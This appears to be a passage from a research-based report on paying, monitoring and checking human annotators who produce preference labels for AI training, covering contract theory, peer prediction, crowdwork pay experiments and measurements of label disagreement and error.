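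Each vendor could get back to 90 per cent detection by checking 190 of its 500 labels, or 38 per cent instead of 10. The four vendors would then make 760 checks in total, while a single vendor would have needed only 190. If the vendors pooled their results, they would not need the extra checks. Repeated pairs would also reduce the problem, because each vendor would need only about 40.

How much evidence vendor A loses depends on where Ana finds the hours to work for the other vendors. If she uses idle time, A receives as many labels as before and can check as many. Vendors can also wait for more evidence, since after four months each of the four will have checked 200 of her labels. Short projects are a bigger problem because the work may end before the vendor has enough evidence to act on.

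### Paying for checked work

A vendor that has some measure of an annotator's care can base pay on it. A pass-or-fail contract pays a fixed bonus if the annotator passes enough checks, while a linear contract pays in proportion to the share of checks passed. Liu and colleagues compare each contract with an ideal case in which the company can see exactly how careful the annotator is.

In the model, the annotator gains G(w) from pay w and loses E(η) from effort, a loss that rises faster as η approaches 1. The company gains μ(η) from the labels and pays w. Most of the shortfall from the ideal case is the extra pay that a risk-averse annotator needs when pay depends partly on luck.

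| Contract | How the shortfall shrinks with n checks |
|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail bonus | In proportion to 1/√(I n log n) |
| Linear pay | In proportion to 1/(I n) |

These rates hold when n is large. I is the Fisher information, which measures how much one check reveals about a small change in effort. For the checks in this model, it equals c²/(1 − c²η²), with η set at the level of care the company wants. If that level is 95 per cent, I is about 3.0 for the repeated pairs in the example and 0.15 for one expert's opinion. Under linear pay, one repeated pair is therefore worth about 20 expert checks.

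Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to 25 per cent of its earlier size under linear pay, but only to about 44 per cent under a pass-or-fail bonus. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract's shortfall can shrink at a faster rate than linear pay's as the number of checks grows, although another contract might have a smaller shortfall for a given number of checks. If the annotator is indifferent to risk, linear pay has no shortfall, because the annotator cares only about average pay.

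The pass-or-fail bonus does worse because annotators adjust their effort to the test. Suppose the pass mark is 90 per cent and Ana is careful enough to expect 96. With ten checks, she could miss the bonus through bad luck, so she has a reason to stay well above the mark. With 1,000 checks, she would almost certainly pass at 96 and could safely be a little less careful. She eases off until the risk of failing matters again, so extra checks reduce that risk more slowly than they would if her effort stayed the same. To keep her as careful as before, the company has to move the pass mark closer to 96.

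The result is very different if effort comes only in distinct levels. Frick, Iijima and Ishii had earlier proved, as Liu and colleagues report it, that the shortfall from a pass-or-fail bonus then shrinks exponentially, as exp(−Θ(n)), where Θ(n) grows in proportion to the number of checks, n. A shortfall of 10 per cent at 100 checks, for example, would fall to about 0.01 per cent at 400. If Ana can choose only between 70 and 95 per cent care, she cannot ease off slightly, so the test only has to separate those two levels. Liu and colleagues consider a continuous choice more natural for annotation, since a person can always skim one more pair.

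In the numerical example, the linear shortfall is about 0.0123/n, where n is the number of checks, and the company's gain in the ideal case is about 0.30. With 50 checks, the shortfall is less than 0.1 per cent of that gain, so the monitoring problem looks almost solved.

However, the contract that achieves this has a negative base payment. Solving the example's equations gives pay of about −0.62 plus 0.83 times the share of matching answers. An annotator at the ideal level of care would receive 0.17 on average, and one who tossed a coin every time would owe the company 0.21. Prolific's minimum rate alone would rule out this contract. Adding 0.21 to everyone's pay so that coin-tossers broke even would more than double the cost of a careful annotator, and the increase would be hundreds of times the shortfall in the theorem.

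A pass-or-fail bonus is easier to use in this respect, because in the same example someone who fails could receive nothing. Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that the pass mark also gives the company clearer control over how careful the annotator will be. They show that the pass-or-fail rate applies well beyond checks with a yes-or-no result, for example to quality scores that follow a normal distribution. Such scores would suit people who write responses or rubrics.

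Splitting work among vendors makes both contracts less effective. If each vendor has 50 checks instead of 200, the formulas imply that its shortfall is four times as large under linear pay and about 2.3 times as large under a pass-or-fail bonus.

### Paying people for agreeing with others

A vendor without experts or gold questions can still compare annotators with one another. If it paid them just for agreeing, they could all choose the first response every time and collect the money. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that use only the annotators' answers and are designed to make honest answers earn more than this kind of shortcut. One common rule pays two annotators for giving the same answer to the same question and deducts money when their answers to different questions match. Annotators who always choose the first response match as often on different questions as on the same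 question, so their bonuses and deductions cancel out.

That rule treats all questions as interchangeable, but comparisons are linked. Someone who learns that poem 1 is better than poem 2 has also learned something about how poem 2 would do against poem 3. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, use these links to design a payment. Suppose Ana compares poems 1 and 2, Ben compares 3 and 2, and Carla compares 3 and 1. Write each answer as +1 if the person prefers the first poem named and −1 otherwise. Ana's payment is

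(Ana's answer × Ben's answer) − (Ana's answer × Carla's answer)

If Ana prefers poem 1 to poem 2, she has some reason to think that poem 1 is strong and poem 2 is weak. Suppose she therefore expects Ben to choose poem 3 with 60 per cent probability and Carla to choose it with 40 per cent probability. Ben's answer is then 0.2 on average and Carla's is −0.2, so Ana can expect to earn 0.4 by answering honestly, lose 0.4 by giving the opposite answer, and earn zero by tossing a coin. The vendor can add a fixed amount to each payment so that she never owes money.

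Chen and colleagues prove that each person does best by being honest if everyone else is honest. They tested their payment rule on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. More than 75 per cent of people would have received a positive payment with their real rankings, compared with about half with random answers. Nobody received any money, so this tested the formula but not how people respond to it. The researchers had also chosen people of the same sex, in a similar age range and mostly from the same part of Japan, to avoid large differences in taste.

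The proof assumes that all annotators have similar tastes to begin with. If Ana likes plain answers and most other annotators like elaborate ones, she may earn more by guessing what they will say. A lab that wants to know what a varied public prefers would then be paying people to hide their differences. The model also ignores the effort of reading carefully. In the example, Ana benefits from that effort only if 0.4 units of bonus make up for the time it takes.

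Collusion is a further problem. Annotators could agree to choose whichever response has the longer first sentence. Their answers would match on each question but vary between questions, so the usual deductions would not cancel their bonuses. Chen and colleagues consider such coordination unlikely because it is complicated, but AI models have made a version of it easy. If Ana and Ben each paste the responses into the same chatbot and copy its choice, their answers will match even though neither has read the responses or knows about the other.

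In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose that the buyer ask an AI model the same questions, sort the questions by the model's answer, and apply the bonuses and deductions within each group. Suppose the model prefers the first response in 500 pairs. Annotators who copy it will choose the first response in nearly all of those pairs, so they will match each other about as often on different questions as on the same one, and earn almost nothing. Annotators who read the responses will sometimes disagree with the model on the same pairs, and the method rewards them for that agreement with each other.

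They tested it on 10,461 comparisons by people recruited through Prolific. Because nobody knew which of the original annotators had cheated, they replaced some of them with simulated cheats. Some copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and others gave the most common answer 90 per cent of the time. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen original annotator would score higher than a randomly chosen cheat. A score no better than chance would give 0.50.

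| Scoring method | Average over simulated crowds | Cut-off for the worst tenth of crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Standard peer prediction | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Peer prediction that accounts for the AI model's answers | 0.85 | 0.77 |

In the worst crowds, the standard method ranked cheats above real annotators more often than not. The new method did much better, but it works best when the buyer uses the same AI model as the cheats. Even then, two sets of answers from the same model had more in common than a third set could explain, so the method's strongest guarantee did not hold. The method can catch people who copy some or all of their answers from an AI, but perhaps not someone who reads the responses and then combines their own judgement with the AI's in a calculated way. Older methods also worked well when few cheats copied from AI or when those who did used many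 different models.

The five AI models tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are several generations old. A newer model may predict people's choices more accurately, which would leave less shared human judgement for the method to reward. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method could reward the wrong kind of agreement if AI models become much better than people at the task.

Multi-homing allows a simpler form of false agreement. Suppose a lab sends the same pair of responses to vendors A and B and pays a bonus when their labels match. If Ana works for both vendors, she may receive the pair twice and can earn the bonus by repeating her first answer, even if she never read the responses. If the lab knew both labels were hers, it could use them to check her consistency at no extra cost.

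## Experiments on pay, labour supply and care in crowdwork

In the models of vendors, annotators do more work for a vendor that pays more, and they work more carefully under the right contract. Researchers have tested both assumptions on crowdwork platforms, where a buyer can offer different people different pay for the same small task. Most of these experiments were on Mechanical Turk, where buyers are called requesters. When one requester offered higher pay, it got surprisingly little extra work, and the quality improved only on some kinds of task.

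### Pay and the amount of work

Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, measured how strongly workers on Mechanical Turk responded to a single requester's pay. They began with records of the pay for more than 600,000 batches of tasks and how long each batch stayed on the site. Automated programs had copied these records from the site between 2014 and 2017. If workers care about pay, better-paid batches should disappear sooner.

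In the raw data, better-paid batches stayed up slightly longer, probably because they also differed in other ways, such as how attractive the work was. To control for these differences, the researchers trained one machine-learning model to predict a batch's pay from its title, description, size, time limit and requester, and another to predict how long it would stay up. Batches that paid more than predicted disappeared slightly sooner than predicted. Ten per cent more pay shortened a batch's time on the site by about 0.8 per cent, or 48 minutes for a batch that would otherwise have stayed up for 100 hours. This is a labour supply elasticity of about 0.08.

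For part of the period, the programs checked the site only every 10 or 30 minutes, so they may have missed the batches that filled fastest. The models also cannot correct for anything missing from the listings. Experiments that set pay at random avoid both problems, and Dube and colleagues found five with usable data. Of the researchers who ran them, only Dube's own group had used them to estimate a requester's power over pay.

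Two of the experiments asked workers who had just finished a small task whether they would do more of the same at a randomly chosen rate. The other three measured whether workers would start a task, using a "honeypot" design that first appeared in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015). The requester posts an ordinary task that asks workers whether they want to hear about future work. The requester then randomly divides those who say yes into groups and offers each group the same new task at a different rate. Each group sees only its own version, so nobody can choose the better-paid one.

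| Task | Decision | Sample | Pay offered | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing paragraphs in Tagalog | Continue | 328 | 10 to 25 cents | 0.23 |
| Tagging pages of the 1850 US census | Continue | 5,184 | 5 to 15 cents | 0.05 |
| Spotting differences between images | Start | 600 | $0.50 or $1.50 | 0.05 |
| Sorting product reviews into positive and negative | Start | 1,800 | 3, 4 or 5 cents | 0.07 |
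| Listing uses for a brick | Start | 338 | 0, 5 or 25 cents | 0.12 |

In the brick experiment, 52 per cent of people offered nothing did the task, compared with 69 per cent of those offered 25 cents. In the review-sorting experiment, the closest of the five to preference labelling, raising pay from 3 cents to 5 increased the share who accepted from 59.5 to 61.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average elasticity across all five experiments, with more weight on the more precise ones, was 0.14. Dube and colleagues put the results of both methods at around 0.1 in the version they published in 2020.

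These experiments measured whether people accepted a small task, not how many hours they would work in a week. It is also unclear how many of those who didn't accept had seen the offer. If most of the 40 per cent who never sorted any reviews had missed the task, nearly everyone who saw it was willing to work for 3 cents, and higher pay could not have raised acceptance much.

### What such a low elasticity implies for pay

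A requester with monopsony power gains from paying less as long as few workers leave. Suppose each task is worth p to the requester, pay is w, and the amount of work it gets is proportional to w^η, where η is the elasticity. Its profit is then proportional to (p − w)w^η. Profit is highest when

w = p × η/(1 + η)

In the running example with a reseller, an annotator's work was worth 28 after handling costs and the elasticity was 2.5. This formula therefore gives pay of 20, as before. If the elasticity were 0.1, pay would be about 2.5, or 9 per cent of the work's value.

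Dube and colleagues use a version in which workers first decide whether to start and then whether to continue. The elasticities for the two decisions add up, so 0.06 for starting and 0.12 for continuing give a total of 0.18, which implies that workers are paid 15 per cent of what they produce. They conclude that the share is less than 20 per cent, while their slides from July 2018 put it at less than 12 per cent. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the total elasticity, with 0.14 giving 12 per cent and 0.25 giving 20.

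Nobody measured what the tasks were worth to requesters, so these percentages describe what a profit-maximising requester would pay if the elasticity were the same at every wage. A constant elasticity is doubtful far from the wages in the experiments. If it were 0.1 throughout, a requester could cut pay by 90 per cent and lose only 21 per cent of its workers. That may be true for a one-off question about bricks, which half the people answered for nothing, but probably not for someone who labels 30 hours a week to pay the rent and would leave once pay dropped below what another job offered.

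Many requesters also have reasons to pay more than the formula suggests. Ho and colleagues chose a base payment of 50 cents so that workers could earn about $6 an hour, rather than seeking the lowest rate that would fill the task. The Russell Sage Foundation, which funds social science, set a minimum wage for crowdwork done with its money. Prolific's $8 minimum has a similar effect. If better pay produces better work, a requester that cares about quality will cut pay less than one that only counts finished tasks.

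There is some evidence that requesters use their power. Dube and colleagues plotted pay against elasticity for six kinds of task and took the pattern as a sign that employers pay less where workers are less responsive to pay. But they had only six data points, and they measured pay per minute of the time limit, which can be much longer than the task takes.

Underpaying workers could also leave requesters with fewer labels than they would buy in a competitive market. At an elasticity of 0.1 this loss is fairly small, because raising pay from 9 per cent of a task's value to the full value, an elevenfold increase, would bring in only 27 per cent more work. The low elasticity therefore mainly affects how workers and requesters divide the money.

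### Why workers with a choice barely responded

Workers on Mechanical Turk could see many requesters' tasks on one site and move between them without a new account. In the models of platform competition, such easy switching would make t₁ small and the elasticity high, which should have made it hard to underpay them.

Dube and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that jobs differ in ways that matter to workers, such as how enjoyable the work is and whether workers can trust the requester to pay. A worker who likes sorting reviews will not leave for a transcription task that pays 10 per cent more. Tasks were also hard to compare, because workers could sort them by payment per task but not by hourly earnings. A 10-cent task that takes two minutes pays $3 an hour, while a 5-cent task that takes 30 seconds pays $6.

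Concentration is another possible cause. Kingsley, Gray and Suri found that 10 per cent of requesters posted more than 98 per cent of the tasks. However, Dube and colleagues point out that a few requesters may dominate because they have more productive uses for the work. They also suggest that Amazon did not make the site easier to search because it had market power too and may have had more to gain from pleasing requesters than workers.

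Task size may also matter. Someone with a free hour can do a review task for one requester and then a survey for another, so accepting one offer doesn't mean giving up the other. This is the idle-time case from the pricing models. An annotator choosing between two 20-hour contracts would probably care more about the difference in pay.

The main lesson for the theory of homing is that t₁ includes more than the trouble of changing vendors. Even if a second account made moving effortless, annotators could still prefer one vendor's projects, trust its payments more, or not know which vendor pays better by the hour. The earlier example, in which having two accounts cut t₁ from 8 to 3 and raised pay from 20 to 25, was based on the assumption that most of t₁ was the trouble of moving, but on Mechanical Turk most of it seems to have come from something else.

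### One requester, one platform and one vendor among several

The elasticity of labour supply to one requester differs from the elasticity to a whole platform. Suppose ten requesters on platform A each get 100 hours of work a week. If one raises its pay by 10 per cent and gains 10 hours, 8 from the other nine requesters and 2 from outside the platform, its elasticity is 1. If all ten raise their pay by 10 per cent, they can't take hours from one another, so each gains only 2 hours from outside and the platform's elasticity is 0.2.

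To model competition between vendors, we also need to know where those 2 hours come from. A higher wage at vendor A takes hours from vendor B if annotators would otherwise have spent them working for B, but not if they would have spent them watching television. Dube and colleagues' estimates are for single requesters, so they cannot show which is the case.

Laitenberger, Viete and colleagues (2018), in *Unemployment and Online Labor*, came closer to measuring a platform's elasticity. They used internal records from Microworkers.com, a smaller platform for similar tasks, covering workers in 657 areas of the United States from 2011 to 2015. They divided tasks into three levels of complexity and compared each level's average pay across all employers with the time workers in each area spent on it. The elasticity was about 0.15. Some of that response could be people moving from easy tasks to harder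 ones, so the elasticity for the platform as a whole may be lower.

This study was not an experiment, and its estimates depend heavily on the method. In the simplest version, workers did not respond to pay at all in areas with unemployment below 5 per cent, while the elasticity was 0.62 in areas where it was at least 20 per cent. The researchers then used national trends in each area's industries to isolate changes in local unemployment that were unrelated to online work. This gave an average elasticity of −0.26, ranging from −0.99 in the areas with the least unemployment to 4.39 in those with the most. Both versions indicate that people respond more to pay when other work is scarce, but the estimates differ too much to establish the size of the effect.

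The study also looked at reservation wages, the lowest pay a person will work for. In its model, these are higher when someone has something better to do, so a person with a day job should need more money to label at ten in the morning than at eight in the evening. Activity on the platform peaked in the afternoon and continued until after midnight. Higher unemployment increased activity most between 7 and 11 a.m., which is consistent with people filling hours they would otherwise have spent at work.

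Workers responded to pay most strongly in the afternoon. In areas with low unemployment, the model predicted that higher pay would reduce the hours worked between 2 and 10 a.m., which is more likely a flaw in the model than a real effect. If the general pattern is right, though, a vendor that needs labels overnight will gain fewer extra hours of work by raising pay than one that can wait until the afternoon.

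When unemployment rose by one percentage point, 11.4 per cent more people registered, but the number of existing users who were active did not increase significantly. Many of those who tried the platform evidently did not stay, which is one reason to be careful about treating registered accounts as a sign of multi-homing.

### Pay and the quality of work

In a 2009 experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, people on Mechanical Turk put jumbled pictures from traffic cameras back in order. The cameras had taken the pictures two seconds apart, so they were hard to sort when traffic was slow, Watts explained in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*. The researchers assigned people to one of three pay grades and to different levels of difficulty without telling them. Those on higher pay sorted more pictures but no more accurately.

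Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, the tendency to judge a value by the first figure one sees. People who were paid more believed the work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than the others. The form of payment did affect quality, as a quota, which pays for finishing a set amount, produced better work for less money than paying for each piece.

Ho and colleagues got a different result six years later. In their first experiment, 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk proofread an article of 500 to 700 words into which the researchers had inserted 20 spelling mistakes. Everyone received a base payment of 50 cents. Some could earn a one-dollar bonus if they found at least 75 per cent of the mistakes that other workers found, some received the bonus regardless of how they performed, and the rest got no bonus.

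People offered a conditional bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than people offered no bonus, and so did people guaranteed the bonus. Fewer than half of the workers offered the conditional bonus earned it, so their average pay was $0.97 instead of $1.50.

The researchers explain the effect of the unconditional dollar by workers' fear of rejection. Because requesters could refuse to pay, a worker who expected more money had more to lose. In their model, a worker chooses the quality of work, q, to maximise

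p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

where p is the base payment, b is the bonus and c(q) is the cost of the effort. The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses. Suppose Ana thinks that careful work would raise her chance of getting the base payment from 80 to 95 per cent. Being careful is then worth 7.5 cents to her if the payment is 50 cents, and 22.5 cents if it is $1.50.

To test this, the researchers promised half the workers that they would be paid if they found just one mistake, and put a mistake near the top of the article. Among workers with no bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than the others. This is direct evidence for the moral hazard in the models of effort.

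Fear of rejection may not be the whole explanation. The reported differences imply that an unconditional dollar still raised the number of mistakes found by about 1.5 among people with the guarantee. The researchers did not test this comparison, but the increase is hard to attribute to fear of rejection if workers fully believed the guarantee. Perhaps some didn't, or perhaps people try harder for someone who pays well.

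A second experiment tested whether people work better out of gratitude for an unexpected raise. The researchers invited 800 people to look at 20 pairs of pictures and say which were identical. People promised $1.50 in advance did about as well as those promised 50 cents and then told they would get another dollar. Both groups did better than people who received only 50 cents. The surprise therefore added nothing, although the workers might still have appreciated the higher pay itself. People did best when they could earn the extra dollar only by judging at least 80 per cent of the pairs correctly.

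Besides losing the worker a payment, a rejection on Mechanical Turk lowered their approval rating, which other requesters could use to exclude people. The threat of rejection could therefore make even someone who worked for dozens of requesters careful, much as shared ratings would make Ana careful at both vendors in the earlier example. The experiment did not test this effect separately, and the rating was of no use on other platforms.

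### How large the bonus has to be

Further proofreading experiments showed that the size of a bonus mattered more than the exact target for earning it. Asking people to find 25 per cent of the mistakes that others found worked about as well as asking for 75 per cent. Asking for 100 per cent did not clearly improve on having no bonus, perhaps because some people gave up. The wording of the target could matter too. People who had to find five mistakes found 1.9 fewer than those who had to find 25 per cent, although 25 per cent of the 20 mistakes is also five. Workers did not know how many mistakes there were, so the percentage may have sounded more demanding.

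A 5-cent bonus on top of the 50-cent base made little or no difference. Across the experiment, each extra dollar of bonus was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found, with smaller gains as the bonus grew. Ho and colleagues use the weak effect of small bonuses to explain why an earlier study of 14 incentive schemes found so little variation in quality, since it offered bonuses of only 3 cents on a 30-cent base.

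That study, *Designing Incentives Inexpert Human Raters*, did find that people were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting how other workers would answer the same questions. This method is useful when questions have a correct answer that most people can find. For preference labels, it has the same drawback as peer prediction when people's tastes differ.

Higher pay does not always improve accuracy, even on questions with a clear answer. In *Crowd IQ*, Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues (2012) gave Mechanical Turk workers questions from an intelligence test and varied their pay. Scores did not rise steadily with pay, but groups of workers with good reputations did better than groups with poor ones. Choosing workers well may therefore sometimes improve accuracy more than raising their pay.

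### Tasks where effort makes little difference

Ho and colleagues also tried two tasks where bonuses did not help. In one, 220 people transcribed handwriting. People without a bonus already got 95.2 per cent of the words right, which left little room for improvement. In the other, 400 people transcribed short recordings of speakers with heavy accents. People without a bonus got only 75.4 per cent of the words right, and none of the three bonus targets produced a significant improvement. They may have been doing their best already, since a bonus does not necessarily help a listener make out an unclear word.

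The researchers call a task effort-responsive if people can do it better by trying harder. As a rough measure, they compared the time each person took with the quality of the result. Each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found in the proofreading task and 0.17 more correct answers in the picture task. They found no significant relationship in the handwriting or speech tasks. They recommend that a requester run a small trial at a fixed rate and try a bonus only if the people who take longer do better work. The test isn't conclusive, because slower workers may be more careful people in general.

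This helps explain the disagreement with Mason and Watts. Their workers received extra instructions, which may have made clear how much care the job needed and so reduced the effect of higher pay. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* cites several other studies in which pay did affect quality, all of them on work whose accuracy the requester could check.

Whether extra effort improves a preference label probably depends on the pair of responses. If one cites an invented court case, an annotator who checks the citations is much more likely to choose the other than an annotator who does not. If both are decent poems, careful annotators may split 60 to 40, and five more minutes of reading will not make their answers more correct. The extra time may still make a label a more honest report of the annotator's preference, but a trial that scored annotators by their agreement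 with the majority would barely detect the difference.

### Bonuses for checking the work of AI models

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment closer to current annotation work. Annotators in the United States received ten items that an AI model had already labelled, and had to correct any errors. The researchers offered some of them a bonus for being among the top performers, but this had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Those offered the bonus made slightly more corrections, including some to labels that were already right.

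Despite this result, other kinds of bonus could still work. When only the top performers get a bonus, an average annotator may see little chance of earning it, as with Ho and colleagues' 100 per cent target. Annotators in the experiment also showed a weak tendency to under-report errors to save themselves work, which suggests that a better incentive could have made them more careful. Attitudes towards AI also affected how people judged the suggested labels.

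None of these experiments varied pay for choosing between two chatbot responses. The gold-question experiment by Liu and colleagues came close, but offered everyone the same bonus. A test of this kind would have to be large, because a small one could easily miss a bonus that worked. If a bonus raised the share of comparisons that annotators read carefully from 70 to 80 per cent, and 80 per cent of careful people agree on each pair, the annotators' agreement with the majority would rise only from 71 to 74 per cent. An experiment would need about 3,500 labels in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise, or about 1,050 with repeated pairs like those in the monitoring example.

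### What a test of homing would need

None of the experiments on quantity or quality changed whether people could work on another platform. Some workers presumably had accounts elsewhere, but the researchers assigned pay at random, so these workers were spread about evenly across the pay groups. The results are therefore averages over people who single-home and people who multi-home. Comparing the two afterwards would not isolate the effect of a second account, since people who seek one may care more about money to begin with.

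A vendor could combine the honeypot design with the test proposed earlier, in which a random half of its annotators get access to a second vendor. If multi-homing makes annotators more responsive to pay, the gap in acceptance between the high and low pay rates should be wider among those with access to both vendors.

The sample would have to be larger than in the existing experiments. The three honeypot experiments together included 2,738 people and measured an elasticity of 0.06 with a standard error of 0.029. By a rough calculation, a new experiment of that size and precision could reliably detect a difference in elasticity between the two halves only if it was at least 0.16, which is more than the elasticity Dube and colleagues found on Mechanical Turk.

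## Measurements of error and disagreement in preference labels

A lab can measure how often annotators agree with one another, with an expert or with their own earlier answers, but each of these rates reflects both carelessness and other causes, such as real differences in taste.

### How often annotators agree

Most public collections of preference labels contain only the majority choice for each pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two collections for which the researchers had every annotator's answer. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot responses. On 39 per cent of pairs, some annotators preferred the first response and others the second, and at least one had more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the difference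 between the two scores as the preference. By the same test, annotators disagreed on 24 per cent of about 12,000 pairs.

The share of split pairs depends on how many annotators judge each pair. If 80 per cent of people prefer the same response in every pair, two annotators will split on 32 per cent of pairs, and four will fail to be unanimous on 59 per cent. Cohen's kappa avoids this problem by comparing annotators two at a time. It also corrects for chance, so 0 means no more agreement than guessing would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. If two annotators would match half the time by guessing and actually match 80 per cent of the time, kappa is 0.6. A version of kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both low.

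Reported agreement is higher in more recent datasets. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students compared outputs using a written criterion for each comparison. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on a similar scale to kappa, was 0.701. But the team had removed 23 per cent of the samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15 per cent because the students could not reach a consensus. The original public release of HelpSteer2 also left out samples with high disagreement. Agreement in a finished dataset therefore partly depends on which samples its developers removed.

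In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80 per cent of 300 randomly chosen samples, compared with 60 to 75 per cent in other work. AI models given the same task agreed more than 90 per cent of the time, so high agreement is not evidence that people rather than models did the labelling.

### Three causes of the same agreement rate

Suppose a lab finds that two annotators choose the same response 68 per cent of the time. Three different groups could produce this rate. In the first, everyone reads carefully, but tastes divide 80 to 20 on each pair. In the second, the annotators would all agree if they read carefully, but each chooses at random on 40 per cent of pairs. In the third, everyone reads carefully and has the same taste, but a fifth of the annotators think a score of 1 means "best" when it means "worst". In all three groups, 80 per cent of labels match the majority.

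| | Tastes differ | Annotators are careless | Some misread the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| One annotator gives the same answer twice | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Who is in the minority | Different people on different pairs | Different people on different pairs | The same fifth of people on every pair |
| What the lab should do | Keep the split, or ask more people | Check more, or replace annotators | Rewrite the instructions |

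The second row assumes that careful people never change their minds. If a dataset has only one label per pair and no record of who gave it, the lab cannot distinguish the three groups. It needs repeated pairs to detect carelessness and annotator identities to detect a misreading.

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the split pairs to find out why annotators disagreed. They linked over 75 per cent of the disagreements to causes such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request, and a pair could have several causes. Length was a factor in 38 per cent of the MultiPref sample and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 sample. Factual errors or broken output in a response were a factor in 14 and 24 per cent respectively. The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes.

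That conclusion may be too generous to the annotators. The researchers' categories describe differences between the responses and don't cover annotators who didn't read them. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a random click can look like a preference for short answers.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives better evidence that some disagreement is legitimate, although its task was classifying texts for research. Its 165 crowd workers in the United States disagreed more on ambiguous texts. A measure of their disagreement was 14 percentage points higher on the texts where AI models agreed least than on those where the models agreed most. Random answering at the same rate on every text would not produce this gap, because it adds more disagreement on texts where careful people would be unanimous. But the workers agreed with experts less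 than AI models did, so ambiguity was probably not the only problem.

When better instructions reduce errors, some of those errors came from misunderstanding. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) found that adding example pictures to the instructions reduced severe errors by about 34 per cent among annotators at professional labelling companies and 14 per cent among workers on Mechanical Turk. Other things equal, the professionals' odds of making a severe error were about a tenth of the Mechanical Turk workers' odds. The errors were in labelling objects in medical images, which have a correct outline.

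Researchers can also ask annotators for their reasons. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) had annotators explain their choices between responses that might reveal private information. An AI model then checked each explanation against the annotator's choice and the scenario. The researchers reviewed annotators with poor explanations by hand and removed some. An unusual choice with a relevant reason suggests a real difference of opinion, while a reason that contradicts the choice suggests carelessness or confusion. The method is less useful if annotators ask a chatbot to write their reasons.

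### How often people agree with themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. They found 683 such pairs in PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot responses, and in 20 per cent of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request was, 36 per cent of 673 pairs differed by that much, although some of the paired requests differed in meaning as well as wording. Among pairs with equivalent meanings, 17 per cent differed by more than 30 points. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

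The researchers then examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had rated the same exchange more than once and changed the score by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 concerned content on which nobody would have a stable preference. For example, one person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, the annotator could reasonably have judged the response in more than one way. Only four looked like confusion about the task or careless reading. Because the 44 cases include only changed scores, they don't show how often people repeat the same score.

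These results complicate self-consistency checks. An annotator who is careful on every pair but has no settled view on 40 per cent of them, and so picks at random on those the second time, will give matching answers 80 per cent of the time. An annotator with firm views who is careful on only 60 per cent of pairs, and picks at random on the rest, will match just as often. A vendor that builds its checks from greetings and other trivial exchanges would penalise the first annotator as heavily as the second. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that personal characteristics such as demographics and ideology explained almost none of the variation. A vendor therefore couldn't screen for consistency by recruiting a particular kind of person.

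### Testing what wrong labels do to a model

Researchers can measure the damage from wrong labels by reversing a known share of the labels in a dataset, then comparing a model trained on the altered version with one trained on the original. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes such a test on the UltraFeedback dataset. A reward model compared the two language models' responses to 2,000 prompts, with ties counted as half a win. The model trained on altered labels won 45.9 per cent of the time when 10 per cent of labels were reversed and 34.5 per cent when 30 per cent were reversed, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the reversals had done no harm.

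These figures are for ordinary direct preference optimisation. The paper's own method, which gives less weight to labels that seem unreliable, won 53.4 per cent of comparisons with 10 per cent of labels reversed and 55.1 per cent with 30 per cent reversed. Oddly, it did slightly better with more wrong labels. The comparison was with a model trained in the ordinary way on unaltered labels, so some of the advantage may come from the method itself and not from correcting for the reversed labels.

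The "clean" labels in such tests may also be unreliable. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9 per cent of 8,000 unaltered UltraFeedback labels. UltraFeedback's scores came from GPT-4, as *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) notes, so this figure measures disagreement between two AI models, not human error. The *PLC-DPO* test also shows that wrong labels are hard to find afterwards. When 20 per cent of labels were reversed, its method gave a randomly chosen reversed label a higher suspicion score than an unaltered one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

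Audits of HH-RLHF, a human-labelled dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, come closer to measuring human error. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a model on the dataset and then reversed the 25 per cent of labels that conflicted with the model's predictions. A language model trained on the edited labels improved more than one trained on the originals. Reversing 20 per cent of the labels in TL;DR, a dataset of summary comparisons, had the same effect. The edits seem to have corrected more labels than they spoiled, but this doesn't mean that a quarter of the original HH-RLHF labels were wrong, because some of the reversed labels were probably for close pairs on which people disagree.

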